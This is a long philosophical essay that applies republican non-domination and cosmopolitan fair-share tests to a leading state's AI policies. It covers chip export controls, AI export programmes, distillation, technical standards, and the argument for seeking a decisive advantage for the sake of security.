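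Simpson argues that republicans must accept that people can have joint power before they join forces, because republicanism relies on this kind of power to control governments. Citizens are supposed to keep the state in check by being ready to resist it together, even when no resistance is under way. If this counts as power over the state, then the villagers' ability to attack counts as power over the Dalit.

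By the same reasoning, a dozen weaker countries would dominate a leading state if they could together stop it from getting the minerals its chip factories need, even if none of them had ever thought of doing so. Niko Kolodny raises a similar objection in a 2023 book that Pettit discusses at length. He argues that if any possible group with a will can dominate, and the mere possibility of interference is enough, there is no escape from domination.

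### How much the replies save

Pettit answers by distinguishing power an agent has from power it might come to have. If someone can interfere with you now, you are under that person's power even if they probably never will. If a hostile group might form one day, you have reason to worry in proportion to how likely that is, but nobody dominates you yet. He adds that an agent must know about its power to have it. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) replied to Simpson along these lines. As Pettit explains the argument, racist customers in a café dominate someone who walks in only if each knows that the others would back him up in telling the newcomer to leave.

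This deals fairly well with the dozen mineral exporters, and it also helps with fears about the future of AI. The more likely a lead is to grow into a decisive advantage, the more dangerous it is, but it doesn't yet give the leader the power that a decisive advantage would.

Pettit's reply is less convincing about Simpson's villagers, who might know that they could act together. It also doesn't apply to the neighbour with the one-day clause, because the trade ministry already exists and knows what it can do. Requiring knowledge seems too lenient, since patients in foreign hospitals would be no safer if a government hadn't noticed that its export law let it switch off the AI there. After the American order to Anthropic in June 2026, a leading state could hardly claim ignorance anyway.

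The neighbour differs from most weaker states in how much protection it has. Pettit doesn't demand complete protection against interference. Some penalties are too trivial to matter, and social pressure is sometimes enough to restrain the powerful without a law. A people has enough security when its representatives can speak frankly, and many countries' representatives can do so with much stronger governments. Pettit's theory therefore doesn't require the guarantee that Wood demands.

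This answer is vague. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, finds that republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for a definite verdict. Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that the idea of a mere capacity to interfere is either far too broad or reduces to a concern with actual interference. So we shouldn't expect to find a specific number of months of lead, or of chips, at which domination begins. We can still say which of two countries is more dominated, and what would reduce that domination.

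Institutional control is the most direct protection. If a contract lets the leading state cut off a customer only after an independent tribunal agrees, the customer no longer depends only on the leader's will. But a state strong enough to need restraining may ignore the tribunal or withdraw from it. Simpson also points out that an equal share of control over a gang won't protect a member if the others decide to attack him. Similarly, a vote in an international AI agency might do little to protect a small state if the rest could combine against it.

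Exit protects a country even when the leader ignores the rules. Pettit reports Kolodny's view that a hierarchy is less objectionable if people can easily escape it, or if it is brief or confined to a few areas of life. Kolodny is writing about relations between individuals, but the point seems to carry over to states. A supplier has little power over a customer who can leave next week. Wood likewise says a poor party to a contract needs suitable alternatives as well as the right to refuse. Exit works less well if every other supplier answers to the same government.

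Coalitions, which the objection from possible coalitions treats as a threat, can also give weak states countervailing power. Pettit suggests that weak states combine against stronger ones, since the strong may have undue influence over international bodies. For example, twenty small countries that buy AI services together could threaten to leave together. The group might then bully one of its own members, since Simpson is right that a group able to resist the powerful can also threaten individuals. But that member might still be better off in the group, especially if it could leave the group more easily than it could leave the leading state.

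These protections support the modest claim that some leads involve more domination than others, and that the difference depends partly on things other than the size of the lead. That is enough to make the domination test usable, though none of the protections would satisfy someone who thinks any uncontrolled power makes people unfree.

### Four questions about an AI lead

Philosophers have begun to apply republican theory to AI, though mainly to companies. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that the firms behind advertising and social media algorithms can influence people's thinking, and even elections in other countries, without being answerable to those affected. The government of a state that leads in AI may also be able to direct such companies. Four questions, drawing on Pettit's and Lovett's conditions, help show how much power this gives it over another people.

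The stakes for a country that depends on foreign AI vary with what it uses the AI for. Losing access would do little harm to a country that uses it to translate tourist brochures, but serious harm to one that uses it to run intensive care units or collect taxes. The stakes can also grow without anyone deciding to raise them, as they would if hospitals stopped training radiologists.

The price of a new contract is often the smallest part of the cost of leaving a supplier. A tax office may also have to move its records, retrain its staff and test the new system before anyone can rely on it. A state with several suppliers can still be dependent, because a single government may be able to stop all of them, as with the two American companies that supplied the EU's cybersecurity agency.

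The power to cut off foreigners' access may lie with a company, a minister acting alone, or a legislature that has to hold a vote. A minister who needs a vote is less likely to act on a whim, which gives foreigners some protection. But the legislature answers to its own voters, who may be glad to see another country punished. Checks and balances inside the leading state therefore give outsiders less control than they give citizens.

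The affected country also needs a way to contest a decision to suspend the service. A right to complain to the ministry that made the decision is almost useless. The country needs a hearing before someone the leading state doesn't appoint, and it needs that hearing before the service stops, because a ruling two years later that the suspension was unlawful won't help patients who needed the service in the first week.

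### Two customers of the same leader

Suppose two countries of the same size buy AI services for their hospitals, ports and tax offices. One, a coastal state, uses three suppliers, one of them based in the leading state, and divides the work among them by region. The other, an inland state, buys everything from a single supplier in the leading state. The leading state's models are a year ahead of anything either country could build, and it has fifty times as much computing capacity as each of them.

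| | Coastal state | Inland state |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Hospitals, ports and taxes | Hospitals, ports and taxes |
| Time needed to replace the leading state's service | Three months | Three years |
| Who can cut it off | The leading state, after a ruling | The leading state, by decree |
| Who can contest this | Neutral arbitrators, in advance | Nobody |

To compare their positions, assume that either country would lose $100 million for every month without the leading state's service. This exaggerates the coastal state's loss, because its other two suppliers would keep working. The leading state then threatens to cut both countries off unless they drop a tax on foreign software companies. Dropping the tax would cost each country $1 billion.

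The coastal state can go to arbitration and begin switching at once. If the arbitrators take more than three months, it will have replaced the service before the leading state can stop it. Even if the leading state ignores the arbitrators and stops the service immediately, the coastal state loses $300 million, so refusing the demand is cheaper than meeting it. Refusing would cost the inland state $3.6 billion, so it gives in. The leading state could extract about twelve times as much from the inland state as from the coastal one, although its technical lead over both is the same.

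The coastal state isn't completely free of the leading state's power. Its government might give in on a minor matter to avoid three bad months, and measuring its loss in dollars leaves out patients who might die during the switch. But its diplomats could refuse an outrageous demand without fearing for the country's future. The inland state fails the straight-talk test even if the leading state never demands anything, because its finance minister can make the same calculation and may decide not to propose the tax.

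Arbitration alone would improve the inland state's position only while the leading state obeyed the rulings. If the leading state stopped, the inland state would again face a loss of $3.6 billion. A fallback might be more reliable. If the inland state bought enough chips to run a downloaded model that prevented three quarters of the damage, it would lose $25 million a month, or $900 million over three years. It could then just about afford to refuse the demand, even though it would still be a year behind in models and far behind in computing capacity.

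The coastal state could also lose its advantage without any change in its contracts. If all three suppliers used chips licensed by the leading state, and that state could revoke the licences by decree, the coastal state would in effect have one supplier, and it might not discover this until it tried to switch.

Comparing suppliers misses some of the power that AI can give. If the leading state's models can break into other countries' power grids, it has power even over countries that have never bought anything from it. Those countries can't escape this power by switching suppliers, and they have no contract that would let them take the matter to arbitration. Their closest alternative would be to repair their systems faster than the leading state could find new flaws, perhaps with help from other countries. A state with three suppliers and excellent contracts might therefore be secure as a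 customer and still have good reason to fear the leader as a possible enemy.

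## Which policies of a leading state are permitted

The coastal and inland states are invented, but the United States already decides who may rent its chips, promotes American AI abroad and accuses Chinese companies of copying its models. It also spends heavily at home and helps to write technical standards. Neither Tan nor Appiah judges any of these policies in the works discussed so far, so the verdicts here are inferences from Tan's rule about fair shares and Appiah's weighing of loyalty against moral demands.

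### Spending at home

In October 2026 the American government signed letters of intent to give four companies up to $389 million for research on energy semiconductors. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026), the money comes from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that supports American chip-making.

Tan would ask whether the government can fund this policy and still pay what it owes people abroad. Appiah would probably permit the policy even if the government had fallen behind on those payments, unless the delay left people abroad in serious need. Neither would ask the government to prove that the policy does more good than spending the same sum on fighting malaria.

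Recruiting foreign researchers is harder to judge, because the countries that educated them lose something. Suppose a poor country spends $100,000 on training an engineer who then joins an AI company in the leading state. Tan and Appiah would both let her go, but Tan could add the $100,000 to what the leading state owes. Appiah would presumably put more weight on her ambitions and be slower to conclude that one government owes the other.

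Government spending on new laboratories or data centres at home passes the domination test because it doesn't let the government interrupt anyone's services abroad. The spending enlarges the lead, and enough of it might one day help produce a decisive advantage, but for Pettit a power that the leader may gain later is not yet domination.

### Denying computing power to a rival

Export controls need more justification than subsidies, because they stop other people from trading. American rules already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 19 November 2026 the American government moved to stop this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide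 a lot of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials consider applications case by case, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power in American export law. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so a company can rent about 760 of them before the rule applies. That is roughly 1 per cent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

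Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may have to wait until early 2027 or later. These forecasts date from a week after the rule took effect, and Z.AI's model was already late for other reasons. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model that it says matches models about three or four times its size.

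The denial is also only partial. On the day the rule took effect, a US House committee released records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, granted between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped". In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had set conditions for such sales, including screening remote users and checking every shipment in a laboratory.

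Under the fair share test, the American government can't defend the remote-access rule as a mere refusal to give. A data centre operator in Malaysia is willing to rent out its chips and Moonshot is willing to pay, but the government blocks the deal. Tan's example of the village with the net implies that the people who lose by this can demand a justification.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defends its rule by arguing that advanced models could support work on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. No people has a right to attack others, so a rule that stopped only such work would take nothing the Chinese were entitled to. But the rule also restricts the training of models that would mostly write software and answer students' questions.

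The government has exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products and posts for online shops and social media, so it can evidently separate some harmless uses from dangerous ones. It could try to do the same for medical models. The best reply is that a recommender is a narrow tool, whereas a large general model built for ordinary programming may also be good at finding security flaws. Restricting the purpose of training through a licence would do little to limit how people later use the model. This argument is strong, but it would justify holding back every large Chinese model indefinitely, whatever its purpose.

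Suppose the rule costs people in China $50 billion a year, and a narrower one, aimed at laboratories with military ties, would have cost them $10 billion and prevented nearly all the same weapons work. Tan could accept the $10 billion loss for the sake of security. The other $40 billion would come from people who are on average much poorer than Americans, and would gain Americans little except market share, so he would probably think Americans were taking more than their due. Appiah would consider whether the rule left people in grave need, and might not find many such people in a country where most have the basics. He might therefore allow more ordinary national rivalry than Tan would, though he would dislike the coercion.

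The rule does better on the domination test than its severity suggests. Washington can tighten it by decree, and Chinese companies have no neutral court to appeal to, but China's government can retaliate and win concessions. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the truce that followed. The United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, and China suspended its new controls and agreed to license exports of several minerals.

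Refusing to sell also creates less dependence than selling on terms the seller can revoke, since a country that can't get the leader's chips has a strong reason to make its own. The verdict would change if the United States aimed to keep China so far behind that it could no longer resist American pressure. Whether the danger of a worse rival winning could justify that aim is a separate question about security.

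### Countries that are no threat

The November rule also affects countries that are not America's rivals. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the American government thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the licence if someone reports the shipments.

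Two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia might have the same chips and the same kinds of customers. The one with an American parent could get its next shipment without a licence, but its Malaysian-owned competitor would have to apply for one.

American officials could reply that the controls on China would be pointless if a Chinese company could evade them through a front company in Kuala Lumpur. They could also point out that an American parent company has executives and assets within reach of American courts, and that a licence requirement is not a ban. These are good reasons for checking buyers, but they don't explain why a Malaysian company that agreed to the same inspections and reporting as its American neighbour should still need a licence when the neighbour does not.

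Under Tan's rule, Indonesia has a much stronger complaint than Singapore, which is about as rich per head as the United States. If Indonesian companies lose business so that America can keep chips from China, a poorer country is paying for a richer one's security, and Tan would want America to bear the cost. Appiah would probably be less troubled by the lost profits, but he would object more strongly if the delay kept a working diagnostic system out of Indonesian hospitals.

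Singapore's wealth doesn't weaken its complaint about domination. Huawei's output is too small to be an easy alternative to Nvidia for a country that needs large numbers of advanced chips. American officials can change the terms, and foreigners can contest them mainly by sending comments to the bureau that issued the rule. The 60-day comment period began only on the day the rule took effect. The American government has also said it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. It is therefore using access to its goods and markets to influence how other governments police their own companies.

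The Biden administration's earlier AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, went much further. It would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. According to Hogan Lovells, the destinations eligible for one of its exceptions were mostly in Europe, and none were in Africa or Latin America. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally repealed most of it.

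The best argument for a worldwide system is that smugglers would otherwise move to whichever country the rules left out. That might justify registering large shipments everywhere, but not refusing chips to a country with no record of passing them on and no ambition to threaten anyone, since its people would lose the benefits and have no say in the decision. Even the remote-access rule covers some harmless companies, because it applies to countries under an American arms embargo, including Haiti. The injustice is small for now, since few Haitian companies need more than 760 H100s.

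### Exports that create dependence

The American government also wants other countries to buy its companies' AI. Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency began consulting the public that October on an American AI Exports Program (International Trade Administration, 2025). The agency's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required groups of companies to offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The government presumes that a package has enough American hardware if American content makes up at least 51 per cent of its value. In most cases Americans must also own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model.

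By July the government had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it announced the first 33 packages. From 30 November, companies could also apply to pursue particular opportunities abroad, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) by the financial news agency 财联社. The International Trade Administration says selected packages may get diplomatic support, access to federal finance and faster export licensing.

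Selling AI to foreigners does better on the fair share test than refusing to sell it, but companies have little reason to seek out countries that can't pay. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the US government to use its AI export programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. The programme would do better on the fair share test if this meant subsidising systems for poor countries, but it could do worse on the domination test if Washington chose customers for the influence it would gain over them.

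The programme leaves buyers some freedom. They can take only part of a package, and in exceptional cases a foreign company may supply hardware or models in its own country, if the Commerce Department decides that this advances American interests. Open-weight models are also eligible with enough American support, unless they come from a country of concern such as China. But none of the four criteria for selecting packages, which include the programme's policy goals and national security, concerns whether the buyer could leave. All 33 packages depend on the same government's export licences, so a customer that divided its work among several packages could still lose access to all of them at once.

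A separate agreement with Qatar shows how much control can remain with the seller. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the United States will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term American officials now use for AI.) Two thirds of the chips are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will run, and the rest are for Qatar's national AI company. American officials will monitor compliance with the security rules.

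There has already been a dispute about a foreign customer losing digital services for political reasons. In February 2025 Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that it had disconnected a sanctioned official but said it had never suspended services to the court itself.

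The case involved one man's email, and he found a replacement. But it shows that a government can cut off a service to a foreign institution's staff through an ordinary commercial supplier, without owning the supplier or accusing the user of breaching a contract. The order that cut the EU's cybersecurity agency off from Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 had a security rationale, but it worked in much the same way. If a similar order cut off a hospital that relied on AI to read scans, patients could die.

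Defenders of the programme can say that buyers choose these systems freely, and that an American offer gives more choice to a country that would otherwise depend on a Chinese supplier. This is a good argument when the offer is made, but it weakens once the country has moved its records and retrained its staff, because the alternative that made the choice free may no longer be practical.

Tan would have little objection to a sale at a fair price under fair trade rules. In Appiah's view, people can become responsible for those who come to rely on them, so the leading state would also have a duty not to cut off the service suddenly. Both could accept the exports if buyers kept a workable alternative, but a contract designed to make leaving impossible would fail the domination test even if the service were free.

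### Copying a model through its answers

A company can distil a rival's model by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This costs much less than discovering everything independently. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they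 have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

American companies have made distillation harder, which is partly why Z.AI's flagship model is late. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese AI companies as under pressure from both the U.S. government's chip rule and their American competitors.

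Developers argue that someone has to pay for the original work. If a competitor can extract most of its value for a small fraction of the cost, investors may stop funding it, which would leave everyone with worse models. A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. China's reply also has some merit. Engineers have always learned from competitors' products, and American companies trained their own models on text from around the world, much of it written by people they never paid.

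Under the fair share test, a company that closes the accounts of customers who break its terms is declining to help a competitor, which is easier to justify than stopping two other parties from trading. Tan would ask whether the rules about who may use a model's answers are fair to poorer countries, as he does with patents. Appiah would care more about what the distilled model is for. He might support the developer against a company making a cheaper shopping assistant, but hesitate if distillation were the only affordable way to get a tuberculosis diagnostic into poor clinics.

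The policy could also affect countries that have never distilled a model. The inland state's best protection against its supplier was to keep enough chips to run a downloaded model, and the best such model in December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, stopping it would leave the inland state with a weaker fallback and increase the leader's power over it. Washington should take this harm into account, but it is not a reason to oblige American companies to train their competitors.

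Some government measures are harder to justify than a company's own safeguards. Suppose the United States threatened to withhold chips from any country whose hospitals used a model that Chinese developers had distilled from an American one. The hospitals would have broken no contract, and the threat would remove one of their few alternatives to American suppliers. Supporters could argue that a ban on copying is pointless if everyone may use the copies, and that customs officers already seize counterfeit goods from shops that didn't make them. But the harm to patients would be more certain than the loss to American developers. A short period of protection might be a reasonable compromise, since a model's commercial lead lasts only months.

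### Writing technical standards

Whoever writes a technical standard can give some companies an advantage in the market. The American government has said that it wants its standards to spread. An official announcing the export programme's call for proposals, quoted by the International Trade Administration, hoped that global AI infrastructure would be "built on American technology, standards, and values". The programme selects packages partly on whether their cybersecurity is consistent with American standards or comparable ones.

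A leading state may promote a good standard. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes its cybersecurity framework for free, and a foreign company can follow it as easily as an American one. Without a common standard, every hospital might have to test for itself whether two systems could exchange records safely.

Suppose a leading state uses its influence to make every AI medical device keep records in a format that one of its own companies has patented, although a free format would work equally well. The company charges $20 a device, and poor countries buy 5 million devices a year, so they would pay it $100 million a year for something they don't need. Tan would say that the leading state can't treat the money as part of its fair share. The policy violates Pogge's demand for impartial rule-making even more directly. Appiah might tolerate a small advantage for home companies if every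 hospital could easily afford the fee, but not if clinics had to buy fewer medicines to pay it.

A standard is usually less dangerous than a remote switch under the domination test, because devices that already meet the standard keep working. But if the leading state alone can revise the standard, an unexpected change could make a foreign manufacturer's whole stock impossible to sell.

A government may reasonably fear that if it stays out of standard-setting, others will write worse standards. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* says that China's open models help to shape technical standards and reduce reliance on American technology. These are good reasons to send capable engineers to standards meetings and argue for better rules, but they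 don't justify a rule that favours the government's own companies and does nothing for privacy or safety.

### Leadership and control in the official plans

The Action Plan lists more than 90 federal measures. It opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The export programme's milder aims are to "preserve and extend American leadership" and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

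China's official language is very different. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, describes AI as potentially "an international public good that benefits humanity". In a 2023 initiative, the Chinese government opposed disrupting AI supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". But in 2017 it also adopted a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

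One test of whether a government seeks leadership or control is whether it could achieve its aim while other peoples remained free to refuse its products and build their own. China could become the main centre of innovation on these terms, and the United States could keep the best laboratories and sell the most popular systems. Unchallengeable dominance fails this test because it requires other countries to remain unable to challenge the leader.

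The aim of reducing other countries' dependence on a leading state's adversaries may or may not be permitted. A country that relied on a Chinese supplier would be freer if it could choose between Chinese and American ones, but it would gain much less if it merely switched to a sole American supplier.

David Fogel, an official at the Commerce Department, called AI exports "a race America has to win". Scott argues that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, because each advance leads to another. If that is right, winning can only mean staying ahead, and a government that must always stay ahead will be tempted to hold others back.

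Trump's phrase may be little more than a slogan, and the policies matter more. The Action Plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which foreign users could keep running even if relations with the United States later worsened. This makes those users less dependent, whatever the reason for the policy.

China's statements also need checking against its conduct. A country that is behind has an interest in condemning monopolies. In rare earths, where China has the stronger position, it announced worldwide export controls much like the coercive measures it says it opposes. But Kimi's downloadable weights give other countries something that Beijing can't easily take back. This counts in China's favour on the domination test, even if Moonshot's motive is commercial.

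### The verdicts

The table gives a policy two rows when the verdict depends on how the leading state carries it out. "Disputed" means that someone who accepts both moderate cosmopolitanism and the domination test could reasonably decide either way.

| Policy | Fair share test | Domination test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research, talent and data centres at home | Passes if the state meets its obligations abroad | Passes | Permitted |
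| Denying a rival computing power for military work | Passes if the controls are narrow | Passes while the rival can answer back | Permitted on conditions |
| Denying a rival computing power for general AI models | Tan would probably object; Appiah might not | Passes for now, but fails if the aim is lasting helplessness | Disputed |
| Licensing chips for countries where buyers may pass them on | Passes if the leader bears the cost and treats equally reliable buyers alike | Passes only if buyers can contest decisions | Permitted on conditions |
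| Refusing chips to countries that pose no threat or risk of diversion | Fails | Fails where they have no good alternative | Ruled out |
| Exporting AI systems that buyers can replace | Passes at a fair price | Passes if leaving is practical | Permitted on conditions |
| Exporting AI systems on terms designed to prevent leaving | May pass | Fails | Ruled out |
| Companies blocking distillation of their own models | Passes in most cases | Passes, though it may weaken other countries' fallback | Permitted |
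| Punishing other countries for using distilled models | Doubtful, especially for poor countries | Fails if it removes their main alternative | Disputed |
| Promoting standards that anyone can use | Passes | Passes if the leader can't revise them alone | Permitted |
| Rigging standards for home companies | Fails | Fails if foreign companies can't avoid or contest them | Ruled out |

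## Seeking a decisive advantage for the sake of security

A government could keep to all the permitted policies and still hope to end up with a decisive advantage. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. National greatness is a poor reason to want a decisive advantage, and the fear that someone worse will gain one first is a much better reason.

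### The worse-rival argument

A decent state might reason as follows:

1. Someone is going to gain a decisive advantage from AI.
2. If we don't gain it, a rival will, and the rival would use it much worse than we would.
3. Only by gaining it ourselves can we prevent that.

The argument concludes that a decent state may seek a decisive advantage in AI. One of its premises is that a state may take power it would otherwise have no right to if doing so saves people from something much worse. The argument does not require compatriots to count for more than foreigners. If its premises are true, a win by the decent state would also make people in Kenya safer, so a strict cosmopolitan could accept the conclusion.

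Nick Bostrom defined the concept of a decisive advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* but did not urge any country to seek one. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to his discussion of collaboration, sets out his "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that people around the world be able to own shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

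Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closer to defending the whole argument. In 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies should seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, as the physicist Max Tegmark quotes him in *The Hopium Wars*. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", as *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy.

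Amodei gave fuller reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argues that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse, whereas AI systems might not refuse. He also worries that each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader may keep getting further ahead. He wants chip sales to the Chinese government to stop, and he hopes that a democratic coalition will achieve "predominance" in powerful AI so that it can contain autocracies as well as defend itself.

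By June, Amodei was comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition he proposed would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Any country that met the coalition's standards could join, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

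Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the best models. Anthropic doesn't call this a decisive advantage, but if a three-year lead is the difference between Marines and swordsmen, a two-year lead can't be far from decisive. The company would also profit from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.

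### Whether anyone has to win

The first premise is that someone will gain a decisive advantage, but the evidence shows only that someone might. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies with different levels of AI technology, deployment and hardware, and ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions. In some runs, the follower caught up by copying the leader's technology. In others, the leader used its AI widely, learned from using it and reinvested the profits, so that even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen without a sudden explosion in the AI's intelligence. Sytsma concludes that lasting dominance is a real possibility but "not an inevitability". His model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and works reliably.

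The argument for seeking a decisive advantage is much stronger if a rival will otherwise gain one than if it only might. Suppose that if the decent state holds back, there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage and a 90 per cent chance that nobody does. If the decent state tries to win, the rival's chance falls to 2 per cent, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the decent state becomes dominant and a 10 per cent chance of war. The attempt then makes the worst kind of domination, the rival's, eight percentage points less likely, but raises the chance that someone dominates everyone else from 10 to 62 per cent.

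War is a plausible risk. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would try to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a monopoly on superintelligence, by hacking the project or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. They are fairly hawkish themselves, and favour strict controls on access to AI chips. A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy in two years has little to gain by waiting, and the rival's assurances of good intentions would do little to reassure it.

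Tegmark thinks the attempt would be self-defeating for another reason. In a race between the United States and China to build AGI, he writes, "the only winners will be machines". If neither government could control the AGI it built, it would matter little which was kinder.

### A kinder winner

Anthropic's evidence for the second premise is that the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech, hack foreign organisations and watch ethnic minorities, above all in Xinjiang. This is a good reason to fear what that government would do with much greater power. But the premise is about how the winner would use its power, while the domination test is about whether anyone else could control that power.

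Suppose the decent state gains a decisive advantage and announces that every country may go on governing itself. Peru's congress can then pass a tax on foreign software, but only because the winner allows it. In four years the winner's voters may elect a president who would not allow it, and Peruvians will have no vote in that election. Amodei's promise that coalition members would keep authority over their own affairs has the same weakness, because if one member had a decisive advantage, the others could not hold it to the promise.

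Amodei sees part of the danger. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and he wants to forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He also worries that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. But most of his safeguards protect citizens from their own governments, and Peruvians would need protection from a foreign government.

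The research organisation Forethought deals more directly with power between countries. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues for a coalition of democracies over a single democracy, because each member would fear losing its power to the others and would demand checks. This would be better for the members, but people outside the coalition would benefit only if the members happened to disagree about how to treat them.

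A kind winner is still better than a cruel one. Censorship and imprisonment are wrongs on top of domination, and a government whose voters care about foreigners is less likely to commit them. But even a state that was right to win would hold power over people who had never agreed to it, and would owe them a way out of its control.

### The same argument in Beijing

A Chinese official could make the worse-rival argument in almost the same words. The official might say that someone is going to gain a decisive advantage, and that the Americans would use it to overthrow China's government. As evidence, the official could cite Amodei, who has written that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and the White House, which says openly that it wants dominance. The official could then conclude that China has to win first to keep governing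 itself.

Americans can rightly reply that an argument isn't false just because the other side can make it too. China's government imprisons its critics, and many Chinese people might be better off if it lost power. But the defender of a decisive advantage claims to be protecting everyone, and most people in the world live in neither country. A voter in Brazil hears each government say that it must be able to dominate the world to stop the other from doing so. She may well think the American government is much the better of the two and still object that it has appointed itself the judge. Gädeke raised the same objection to justifying domination by its good effects, and it applies even if the American government's judgment is correct.

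The more the United States does to achieve dominance, the more reason Chinese officials have to believe that only winning will keep them safe. Their response will then alarm Washington and give American officials more reason to believe the same about the United States.

### Stopping a rival without taking its place

The third premise is that a state can stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage only by gaining one itself. But it can instead keep roughly level with the rival, help threatened countries defend themselves, and deny the rival the means of getting too far ahead.

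Amodei argues that only a country with "comparably" powerful AI can resist drones, cyberattacks and propaganda made with powerful AI. This gives democracies a reason to keep up, but it doesn't show that they have to be so far ahead that nobody could resist them.

Amodei has two reasons for wanting more than a balance of power. The balance might be unstable, since a small lead could grow quickly once AI is designing better AI. And several powers could each use AI to repress their own people without any of them conquering the others. The risk of instability is a good reason to want some margin of safety. Repression inside a rival state is a terrible wrong, but a state that sought power over the whole world to end it would need a much stronger argument than self-defence.

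Anthropic adds that a wide lead would make AI safer. If companies in the two countries were nearly level, they might skip tests to release their models sooner, and governments might be afraid to regulate them. This seems plausible, but it would justify using a year's lead to slow down and test more carefully, not to get further ahead.

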